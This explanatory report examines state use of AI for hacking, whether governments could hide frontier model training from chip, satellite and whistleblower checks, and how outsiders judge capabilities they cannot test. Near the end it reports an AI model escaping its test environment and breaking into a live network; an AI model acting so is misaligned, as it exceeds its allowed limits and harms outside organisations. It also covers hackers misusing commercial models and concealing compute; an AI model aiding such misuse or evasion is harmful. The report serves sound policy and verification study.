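State-sponsored hackers may use Claude because they don't have access to their government's best tools. The term "state-sponsored" covers army officers, intelligence staff and contractors like i-Soon. A small contractor that sells stolen inboxes for a few tens of thousands of dollars will use whatever is cheap and convenient. Even inside an intelligence agency, most staff might lack clearance to use a secret model.

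An agency with a better model would also have reason to save it for difficult targets. Using it on a poorly defended company would gain nothing and might expose the agency's methods to rivals. The Iranian group CyberAv3ngers did not need advanced tools to break into industrial controllers at American water utilities in 2023, because many of the devices still had their default password or none at all. OpenAI later found that members of the group had been asking ChatGPT about default passwords for other industrial equipment. Because the targets were so poorly protected, the attacks and the queries show almost nothing about the limits of Iranian hacking.

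Some uses look more like experiments. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. The program sent written requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands that came back. These commands collected information about the computer and copied documents, which an ordinary script could have done. The hackers may have been testing an idea, or hoping that security software would find changing commands harder to recognise.

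The evidence is also lopsided because investigators and AI companies can see only some uses of AI. LAMEHUG reached its model through an online service, which left traces for investigators. If the same hackers had run Qwen on their own computers and used it to plan their attacks, no AI company would have seen it, and the victim might have found only ordinary malicious code. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. A count of state hackers on commercial services therefore leaves out those who run models privately, as a careful intelligence agency presumably would.

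These cases also don't show what the best commercial models can do for a state. Axios points out that all of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos. The public had no access to Fable or Mythos for most of that period, but the governments had evidently found the weaker models good enough for much of their work.

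Outsiders can learn something from the use of public models about how widely a better tool has spread. GTG-1002 had the skill to build a complicated attack system, and it was targeting major technology companies and government agencies. It still chose Claude, despite the invented results and the risk that Anthropic would notice. That group, at least, probably had no better model available in September 2025. If an American intruder were caught using Mythos, the same reasoning would apply to that operator, but outsiders still would not know what other parts of the NSA keep for their hardest targets.

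## Whether a government could hide the building of a frontier model

If part of an agency keeps a better model for its hardest targets, the agency may have trained it from scratch, adapted a company's model on classified data, or copied a model that someone else trained. An outsider would have a fair chance of noticing a large training project, but almost none of noticing that a model had been copied.

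### What each kind of project needs

Developers measure a training run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a news report by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish as adding that people often overestimate the figure and that many of the models took far fewer.

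Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a yardstick, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, 10^26 operations take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, or 10,000 running for about 290 days. In an online discussion of Kaplan's statement, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models took about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing, half the commenter's earlier estimate. The commenter also pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's best models for hacking, used more.

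A data center's power demand can be estimated from its number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 at 150 to 200 megawatts. At those rates, 29,000 chips would need roughly 35 to 60 megawatts.

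Large training runs also need people on site, because the equipment often fails. Teague and colleagues cite a run in which Meta used 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. A developer starting from nothing also needs researchers, and computing power for the experiments that come before the final run.

Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one. If it takes 1% of the computing used in the original training, 1,000 H100s could do it in about a month. Running a copy takes even less. The table gives rough figures, and the staff numbers are guesses.

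| Project | H100s | Electricity | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model from nothing with 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 35–60 megawatts | Hundreds | 100 days, after a year or more of preparation |
| Adapting a company's model | 1,000 | 1–2 megawatts | Dozens | A month, plus time to prepare the data |
| Running a copied or open-weight model | 8–100 | 10–100 kilowatts | A few | Days |

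Thousands of people download open-weight models, so a government that downloads one would not stand out. If it steals a model, the theft is what someone might detect. An agency that adapts a company's model usually needs the company's help, so some of the company's staff will know that the project exists, as Anthropic's engineers at the NSA reportedly do. Satellites and sales records are of little use for detecting any of these projects, and mainly help detect a government's efforts to train its own frontier model.

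### Chip purchases

A handful of companies make the parts of an advanced AI chip, and one of them, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. In a review of ways to verify international AI agreements, Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to make sure none leave. Servers around the world could also locate future chips by sending them signals and timing the replies, since a quick reply means the chip must be nearby.

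Both methods require access to the chips or changes to them, and governments have not agreed to either. For now, outsiders rely on sales records and company documents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unexplained.

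That is precise enough to rule out a secret project on the scale of the largest AI companies' total computing, but far too coarse to rule out a single large training run. If the unexplained chips are about as fast as H100s, a project with 29,000 of them would account for about 3% of the total.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) cites a report that China's spy agency has been running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get advanced chips. Days later, Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang* (2026) relayed news that a data centre in China with ties to a suspected asset of that agency was using powerful Nvidia chips. Chips evidently get past export controls, and outsiders discover some of these cases, but nobody can say what share.

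The American government does not need to smuggle chips, because it can buy them legally from an American company and classify the contract. It can also rent them from a cloud provider, in which case the sales records will correctly list the provider as the owner.

### Buildings, heat and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat distinguishes it from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need the kind of cooling towers or chillers that usually serve much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits entirely inside a 12-metre container.

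They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10 megawatts or more (about 10,000 H100s) if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that the evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from one open-source project, where a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

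Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The 29,000 chips in the example are well within that range.

Satellite images work best on sites that nobody is hiding. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The images showed where the buildings had replaced villages. Cottier and Bye estimated that the site could supply its AI equipment with up to 286 megawatts. They also estimated that it had only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a difference that satellite images alone would not have revealed and that is partly due to Huawei's chips being worse than Nvidia's.

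Even in the United States, open-source researchers miss a lot. Epoch AI, which published Cottier and Bye's study, said that some data centres are too obscure for it to find and that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI wrote that even with a perfect analysis of a building, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

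The main weakness of satellite surveillance here is probably that a government does not have to hide a building if it can hide what happens inside. The NSA's data centre in Utah is no secret, and its designers planned for about 65 megawatts, but outsiders do not know how many AI chips it contains. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a research institute with government ties that counted more than 250 AI data centres in China built or announced by mid-2024. Strider itself found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved had documented ties to the military or similar bodies. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has an interest in finding such ties, but even a much lower count would leave many places where a military project could look like an ordinary one.

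Aerial photographs of a data centre cannot show how capable a company's unreleased models are. Anthropic's large data centres are hardly secret, but the charts that Kaplan published in December included three models, from August, September and November, that the company had not released. 机器之心 describes the November model as a clear advance on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most offices, a data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. The method also requires the electricity company's cooperation, which a foreign investigator is unlikely to get if the local government is running the project.

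A data centre is usually easier to spot while it is being built than when it is running. Teague and colleagues studied data centres on the seabed, where satellites would struggle to detect the heat. They found that building one would involve shipyards that make pressure vessels and a small fleet of cable-laying ships, both of which outsiders can watch. They also consider the seabed an unlikely choice because technicians could not reach the equipment to repair it.

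Outsiders can also read too much into an image. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex in the Chinese capital may hide a data centre for building general AI. Webster admits that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that the Communist Party would conceal it. Like Turchin's argument about secret AI projects, this reasoning applies equally well to any large, secured building.

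### Recruits, leaks and whistleblowers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre involves many people, from AI researchers to the technicians who install the air conditioning. Any of them might reveal a secret project. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and consider them useful for checking a wide range of claims.

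This optimism does not apply well to a secret military project. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want the checks to work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects whistleblowers because countries would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. Staff at an intelligence agency may think their project protects the country, and they risk prison if they discuss it.

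The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The American public learned about the bomb in August 1945, but Soviet spies inside the project had been reporting on it for years. A large project can therefore stay secret from the public even when the rival it is meant to surprise knows about it. GENIE also grew to nearly 2,000 staff before Snowden's leak revealed it to the public. The absence of a leak is modest evidence that no project employing thousands exists, but almost no evidence that a team of a dozen doesn't.

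Recruitment is another possible sign, because few people have trained a frontier model and their colleagues would notice if 50 of them left for jobs they could not describe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies could look for payments connected with hiring or with renting chips, but concludes that AI research seems harder to detect than past secret weapons projects because only chips and data centres take up much physical space. Hiring could also have an ordinary explanation. Trump told agencies in June to hire AI specialists faster, which could have been a way to staff a secret laboratory, but agencies would need the same specialists to install commercial models.

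### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, whose inference about foreign bomb projects came up earlier, discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium atoms occasionally split without a neutron hitting them. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he went to the university library to read the journals and see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery.

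They had not responded. The leading Western physicists who had been writing about fission had also stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Flyorov was right, as American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940 under a voluntary arrangement with the journals. But his letter was not the only reason for the Soviet project that began later in 1942, because spies had sent Soviet intelligence detailed reports on British work on a bomb in the autumn of 1941.

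His inference was strong because fission had been among the most exciting subjects in physics, the silence was sudden, and many of the people who stopped publishing had no obvious commercial reason to do so. But he could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got or whether a bomb would work. A search for missing papers could have misled him about Germany, where Otto Hahn's group kept publishing some of its fission research during the war even though the government had a secret uranium project.

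### Why silence means less in AI

AI companies have become much quieter about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the comparison is imperfect because the researchers changed some of the criteria and the set of companies. But developers do keep details of training secret, and they did so before 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, the computing it had used and how it had built the training data, citing both competition and safety.

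Competition is enough to explain most of this silence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR studied internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. An observer who applied Flyorov's reasoning to every gap in the literature would suspect a weapons project at every leading AI company.

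METR could tell readers that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it, whereas Flyorov had to infer from the contents pages that something was missing.

Public figures for China do not show a comparable drop in publishing. Stanford's AI Index credited China with 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023, more than any other country. But that total would barely change if the country's 200 best researchers stopped publishing, so it is a poor test. Foreigners can also mistake lost access for a drop in publishing. In 2023 China's main academic database, CNKI, cut foreign subscribers off from some collections, including theses and conference papers, though Chinese researchers were still writing them.

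A better test would track individual researchers. If several specialists in training large models stopped publishing within a few months of each other but stayed at a university or military institute, a commercial explanation would be less likely. Nobody appears to have published such a count for frontier AI, in China or elsewhere. The test would also miss researchers who already worked at a company that publishes little, as many of the best now do.

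### How efficiency changes the answer

The figures above are for a training run in 2026. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power, so a project to build one gets easier to hide each year.

Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. A later estimate, in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about sixfold. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips today. With the same type of chip and the same training time, a model of equal ability would need about 11,100 chips (100,000 ÷ 3²) two years later at the threefold rate, or about 2,800 (100,000 ÷ 6²) at the sixfold rate.

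At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for every 5,000 H100s, a site with 11,100 chips draws about 13 megawatts and one with 2,800 draws a little over 3. Only the larger site is above the threshold at which satellite searches have worked. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year.

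Scher and Thiergart also worry about distributed training, in which several smaller sites train the same model. They expect a determined government to be able to hide 5,000 chips at a time if it can get them, which is another reason they prefer tracking chips. How well distributed training works at the largest scale was still uncertain when they wrote.

Kaplan's statement therefore alarmed some people who had hoped governments could enforce an AI treaty by watching large data centres. In the discussion backslashN started, one commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than supporters of such a plan had assumed. The commenter who had estimated Opus's computing replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5. If so, a government starting today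 would have to hide tens of thousands of chips.

A hidden project would also need the newest methods. The calculation assumes that its staff learn of every improvement immediately, but companies keep many of these secret. The staff would have to steal them or discover them independently, and would need more chips until they did.

The falling cost of building a model with a given level of ability does not give a government agency a lead, because the companies benefit from the same improvements and have far more chips. In two years they will have built more capable models. An older model quickly becomes less useful for hacking once software makers have used better models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. A small hidden site is enough for a government that wants to match an old model, for instance because it cannot buy one.

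The exception is a better training method that only the agency knows. If its researchers found a method six times as efficient, they could get as much out of 29,000 chips as a company gets out of 174,000. Satellite images of the building would not reveal the improvement.

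## What outsiders can infer about capabilities they cannot test

Chip sales and missing papers may suggest that a secret project exists, but they don't show how good its model is. The best way to find out is an outside assessment, in which people who neither built the system nor operate it judge what it can do. If nobody lets assessors in, outsiders have to reason from the models they can test and from how governments behave.

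### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs access to the model itself, and enough time and computing power to draw out its best performance. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute gave each model five attempts at every short task and up to 100 million tokens for each run through a simulated network. The institute still thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not adjusted its setup for them.

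The assessor also needs to know which tools and data the operator has connected to the model. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen argues that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers combine the model with the software that runs it, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, benefits when the threat looks large, but public tests do leave out the passwords an agency has stolen and its maps of a target's network.

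Tests have to suit a system's intended use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that AI developers seldom specify a precise use, which makes it impossible to judge whether a system is safe enough. They write about the safety of military AI, but the same problem affects judgements of ability. A model's score at attacking web servers is weak evidence of how well it would attack a naval radar.

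Finally, the assessor must be free to publish, or nobody else will learn the result. The table shows how each form of secrecy affects these four needs.

| Form of secrecy | The model | Its tools and data | Suitable tests | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Only with clearance | Only with clearance | The best ones may be secret too | None without official permission |
| Restricted release | Chosen users only | Chosen users know their own | Possible for chosen users | Depends on the developer's terms |
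| Internal deployment | By invitation | By invitation | Possible for invited assessors | The developer may remove details |
| Withheld publication | Often available to the assessor | Often available to the assessor | Possible | Partial |

The reported halt to CAISI's publications, for instance, removed only its freedom to publish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that an invited outsider can learn a lot, though little of the evidence may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The records covered unreleased models,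 but METR did not ask to try them and was not given the chance, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

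Their estimate relied partly on an index that combines scores from many tests, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) considers the finding significant but adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

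Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that some of this material was hard even to describe without revealing it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is plausible, but it would also be a convenient reason for removing anything embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know whether that happened.

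Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other research before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

But METR did criticise Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not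 adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

None of this work measured hacking, but it affects how far ahead outsiders should assume unreleased models are. If progress has doubled in speed, a model that a company withholds for three months may be as far ahead of public models as one withheld for six months used to be.

An intelligence agency would probably not offer even these terms. METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing, whereas an assessor with a security clearance might not be allowed to say that the assessment took place.

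### Setting a minimum

Even without an invitation to test a state's systems, outsiders can estimate the minimum capability it is likely to have. A well-funded state can normally use the best public models, because it can buy access openly or through a front company. It may also get more out of them than the public does, since a supplier can turn off a model's refusals for a government customer. The estimate is less certain for China, because the leading American companies do not offer their models there and close the accounts of hackers they catch.

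Unreleased company models are a reason to raise estimates of the American government's capabilities. In November, Anthropic had a model that was clearly ahead of its best public one, and the June executive order lets companies give the government early access to their models. But outsiders seldom know which unreleased models an agency has received, so they cannot include those models when estimating the agency's minimum capabilities.

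Open-weight models show what any state can run on its own computers without a supplier monitoring its use. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated how far these models trail closed ones, which users can access only through the developer or its partners. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

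Barry used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines about 15 tests of hacking skill. Ho writes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that most of these tests involve building exploits. The Cyber ECI is modelled on Epoch AI's general index, which assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the scores. Researchers can then compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. To convert a gap in scores into months, they look up when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level.

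The AI Security Institute got a similar answer from its own tests. In July it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the institute's simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The institute gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

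In December the institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. It had tested both models on three new networks with stronger security, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, published the model's weights in November. So about five months after the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Mythos 5, any foreign government could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

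Such models are cheap to run. The institute estimated that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either of the Claude models that GLM-5.2 had matched. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six versions of it, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

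The measured lag depends on the tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability. But the online analysis *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If Epoch AI's cyber tests understate it as much, open-weight models would be about a year behind. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which can make the models perform worse.

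### Why there is no firm maximum

All these figures describe models that outsiders have tested. They would be the same even if an agency had a much better model. An agency may also have improved an ordinary model with secret data or found a training method that nobody else knows.

A country's computing power loosely limits the AI capabilities it could be hiding. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China is therefore unlikely to be secretly ahead in every kind of AI, but it could still lead in one kind of hacking, because a single training run needs only a small part of its share.

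### When would China catch up?

Kuntz and Williams, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote about China's AI hacking abilities in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026). They said that, according to "most assessments", China either already had AI with hacking abilities like those of the leading American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, or would develop it in slightly less than a year.

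They acknowledged that the timing was difficult to estimate. In the main text, they did not name the assessments or explain how they were made, so a reader cannot tell whether the assessments rested on published tests, classified intelligence or the opinions of a few experts. They also did not say whether "China" meant its companies or its government. The estimate allows any date from the past to almost a year ahead, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

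Elsewhere in the report, Kuntz and Williams assume a shorter delay. They recommend that American agencies not keep for spying any zero-days found during government reviews of new models, because a rival could reasonably be expected to find the same flaws within a few months. Their case would be weaker if China needed a full year.

Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google employees were among the people who commented on it. Google sells cyber defences, so it has an interest in the threat seeming close, though this does not show that Google influenced the estimate.

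Kimi K3.1 Pro has since supported the estimate as far as Chinese companies are concerned. It came out in October, six months after Mythos Preview and four months after Mythos 5. But for China to have "already" had such a model, it would have had to keep one hidden, and Kimi's success is not evidence that it did.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A government's behaviour can also be evidence. The NSA's eagerness for company models is evidence against a hidden government lead. A simple calculation shows how much such behaviour could matter, though its numbers are illustrative and not estimates of any real agency.

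Start with a 10% chance that an agency has an undisclosed lead. Suppose it would urgently seek company models with a probability of 30% if it had one and 90% if it did not. Now picture 1,000 agencies like this. Of the 100 with a lead, 30 seek company models. Of the 900 without a lead, 810 do. Only 30 of the 840 agencies that seek company models therefore have a lead, which is about 3.6%. In symbols:

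P(lead | seeks models) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036

The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| What outsiders see | Chance of a lead beforehand | Chance of seeing this if there is a lead | Chance of seeing this if there is none | Chance of a lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency urgently seeks company models | 10% | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Agency urgently seeks company models | 50% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
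| Agency urgently seeks company models | 10% | 70% | 90% | 8.0% |
| Agency urgently seeks company models | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Agency shows no interest in company models | 10% | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Agency says nothing about its own models | 10% | 99% | 95% | 10.4% |

Someone who starts at 50% still ends up at 25%, so two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree. The result also depends on why agencies want company models. If an agency with a lead would often buy them anyway, to measure its rivals or equip staff who lack clearance, the 30% should be higher and the purchases are weaker evidence.

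An agency that was ahead only at breaking into one make of router would need company models for everything else, so it would seek them about as eagerly as an agency with no lead. In that case the chance stays at 10%. The NSA's purchases are therefore much stronger evidence against a better general model than against a narrow advantage.

An agency's silence barely changes the estimate of its capabilities, because nearly every agency keeps quiet whether or not it has anything to hide. Ignoring company models would be more suspicious, but outsiders would need to see the agency's purchases to notice. They know something about the NSA's purchases because officials talk to reporters, but they know so little about what China's Ministry of State Security buys that they can infer almost nothing from a lack of reports.

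The NSA's use of Mythos, the engineers in its offices and Kosiba's August speech could all have the same explanation, such as a wish to equip staff quickly, so it would be a mistake to repeat the calculation for every news story. Treating these three as independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the one in the example, would reduce the probability from 10% to 0.4%, which is too large a drop.

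### From a test score to a real operation

Even if a secret model's test scores leaked, outsiders would not know how well the model worked against a real target. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks, for example, have no defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

Equal scores can hide large differences in stealth, which matters a great deal in espionage. Suppose two models both complete every step of the institute's 32-step attack. If each step by the first model has a 1% chance of alerting a defender, that model has a 72% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.99^32). If each step by the second has a 5% chance, its chance of finishing unnoticed is only 19%. These percentages are invented too, and the calculation assumes the steps are independent.

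Finishing the attack may not be enough either. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why it is hard to test AI for work such as diplomacy, sanctions and the use of force. Governments can choose from an almost unlimited range of actions. Their opponents hide what they want and believe, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. Governments also pursue several aims at once, so people may disagree about what counts as success.

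When a cyber operation serves foreign policy, a test could measure whether an AI system can break into a network, but not whether the operation is worth carrying out. Suppose the system disables a rival's air defences for an hour, as planned. The rival then finds and closes the access that an intelligence agency had been using to read the rival's mail, and retaliates against a power company.

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of papers published between 2018 and April 2026 and found only 12 that evaluated AI for this kind of work. They relied mainly on titles and abstracts, so they may have missed papers that discuss the subject only in passing. They also could not find secret evaluations, and governments may have carried out many. They conclude that "the most consequential deployments are the least visible", because governments hide how they use AI and their suppliers have commercial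 and contractual reasons to say little.

One proposal is to divide the work into small tasks that assessors can test, and leave people to combine the results. Another is to use invented scenarios that contain no secrets. In cyber operations, an assessor could test whether a model evades a particular security product on a copied network, without learning whom the agency wants to attack. Such a test would fill a gap, though it would not show how well the model performs when an alert defender changes the network partway through an operation.

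Accidents provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, according to Booz Allen, an AI model found unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. This shows that a model's skill can carry over to a real target, but calculating a success rate also requires counting the failures, which only the operator can do in a secret campaign. Even the operator may miscount, because defenders who spot an intruder sometimes watch without revealing that they have noticed.

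## Whether this is an arms race, and whether secrecy makes it more dangerous

Governments find a rival's secret AI as hard to judge as outside researchers do, but they have to act on their guesses. If American officials believe China is ahead, they may rush a hacking agent into use before anyone has tested it properly, and China may do the same in reply, which many people would call an arms race.

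### Does the term fit?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, does not think the military AI competition is an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he said that academics reserve the term for two countries whose competition pushes military spending above normal levels. Bloomberg had put AI at about 1% of the American defence budget. Scharre instead described an "adoption competition", in which the United States and China can both get roughly the same AI and the advantage depends on which military learns to use it. If American forces are five to ten years behind the best AI available, he argued, it makes no difference that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months.

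Scharre's argument is weaker for cyber operations than for the rest of the military. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced it, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal to a state cyber unit. He also expects AI adoption to be faster in cyberwarfare than in physical warfare.

Spending may also be the wrong measure of an arms race. Political scientists distinguish quantitative arms races, in which states compete over the number of weapons, from qualitative ones, in which they compete over technology. In *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, Craig and Valeriano (2016) point out that a better weapon does not always cost more. A cyber unit that replaces last year's AI model with this year's may become much more capable on the same budget.

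Craig and Valeriano examined whether evidence supported talk of a cyber arms race. They looked for pairs of states that were arming unusually fast and in competition with each other. Their first pair was the United States and Iran. Cyber Command's budget rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total American defence spending was falling. Iran's cybersecurity budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015.

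These figures are weak evidence of a race. Cyber Command was new in 2010, and new organisations usually grow faster than old ones. The Iranian figures begin three years after the discovery of Stuxnet, so they cannot show whether spending jumped because of it. They may also be very inaccurate, since Craig and Valeriano cite an estimate from a congressional hearing that Iran had invested over $1 billion.

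The order of events is more persuasive. Iran set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012, less than two years after Stuxnet was discovered. That August it wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The following January an American general said that Stuxnet had "generated a reaction" in Iran, called for more spending on cybersecurity and announced plans for 1,000 more cyber staff in his command.

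For their second pair, North and South Korea, Craig and Valeriano relied on defectors' estimates of the number of North Korean hackers and on the number of South Korean web servers that used encryption. The server count probably reflects online shopping more than defence. But South Korea created a cyber command in 2010, after attacks on its government and banks in 2009, and its defence ministry cited the threat from North Korea. Craig and Valeriano conclude that both pairs were in cyber arms races, but accept that they cannot prove that one state's build-up caused the other's.

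The main objection, made in Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Arms Proliferation and Arms Races*, is that states may develop cyber tools simply because technology is advancing. The same is true of AI. Every large organisation bought more of it in 2026, including many with no enemies. Many statistical studies count a build-up as rapid only if military spending or staff grow by at least 8% a year for three years in a row. Cyber Command's planned AI spending would not meet that threshold, because it jumps in 2027 but falls by 2029.

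The United States and China may not be racing equally hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that many Americans believe a race is under way, but that China does not yet appear determined to race to build AI far more capable than people. Each side can still react to what it imagines about the other. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by a Google company, as a sign of American state power.

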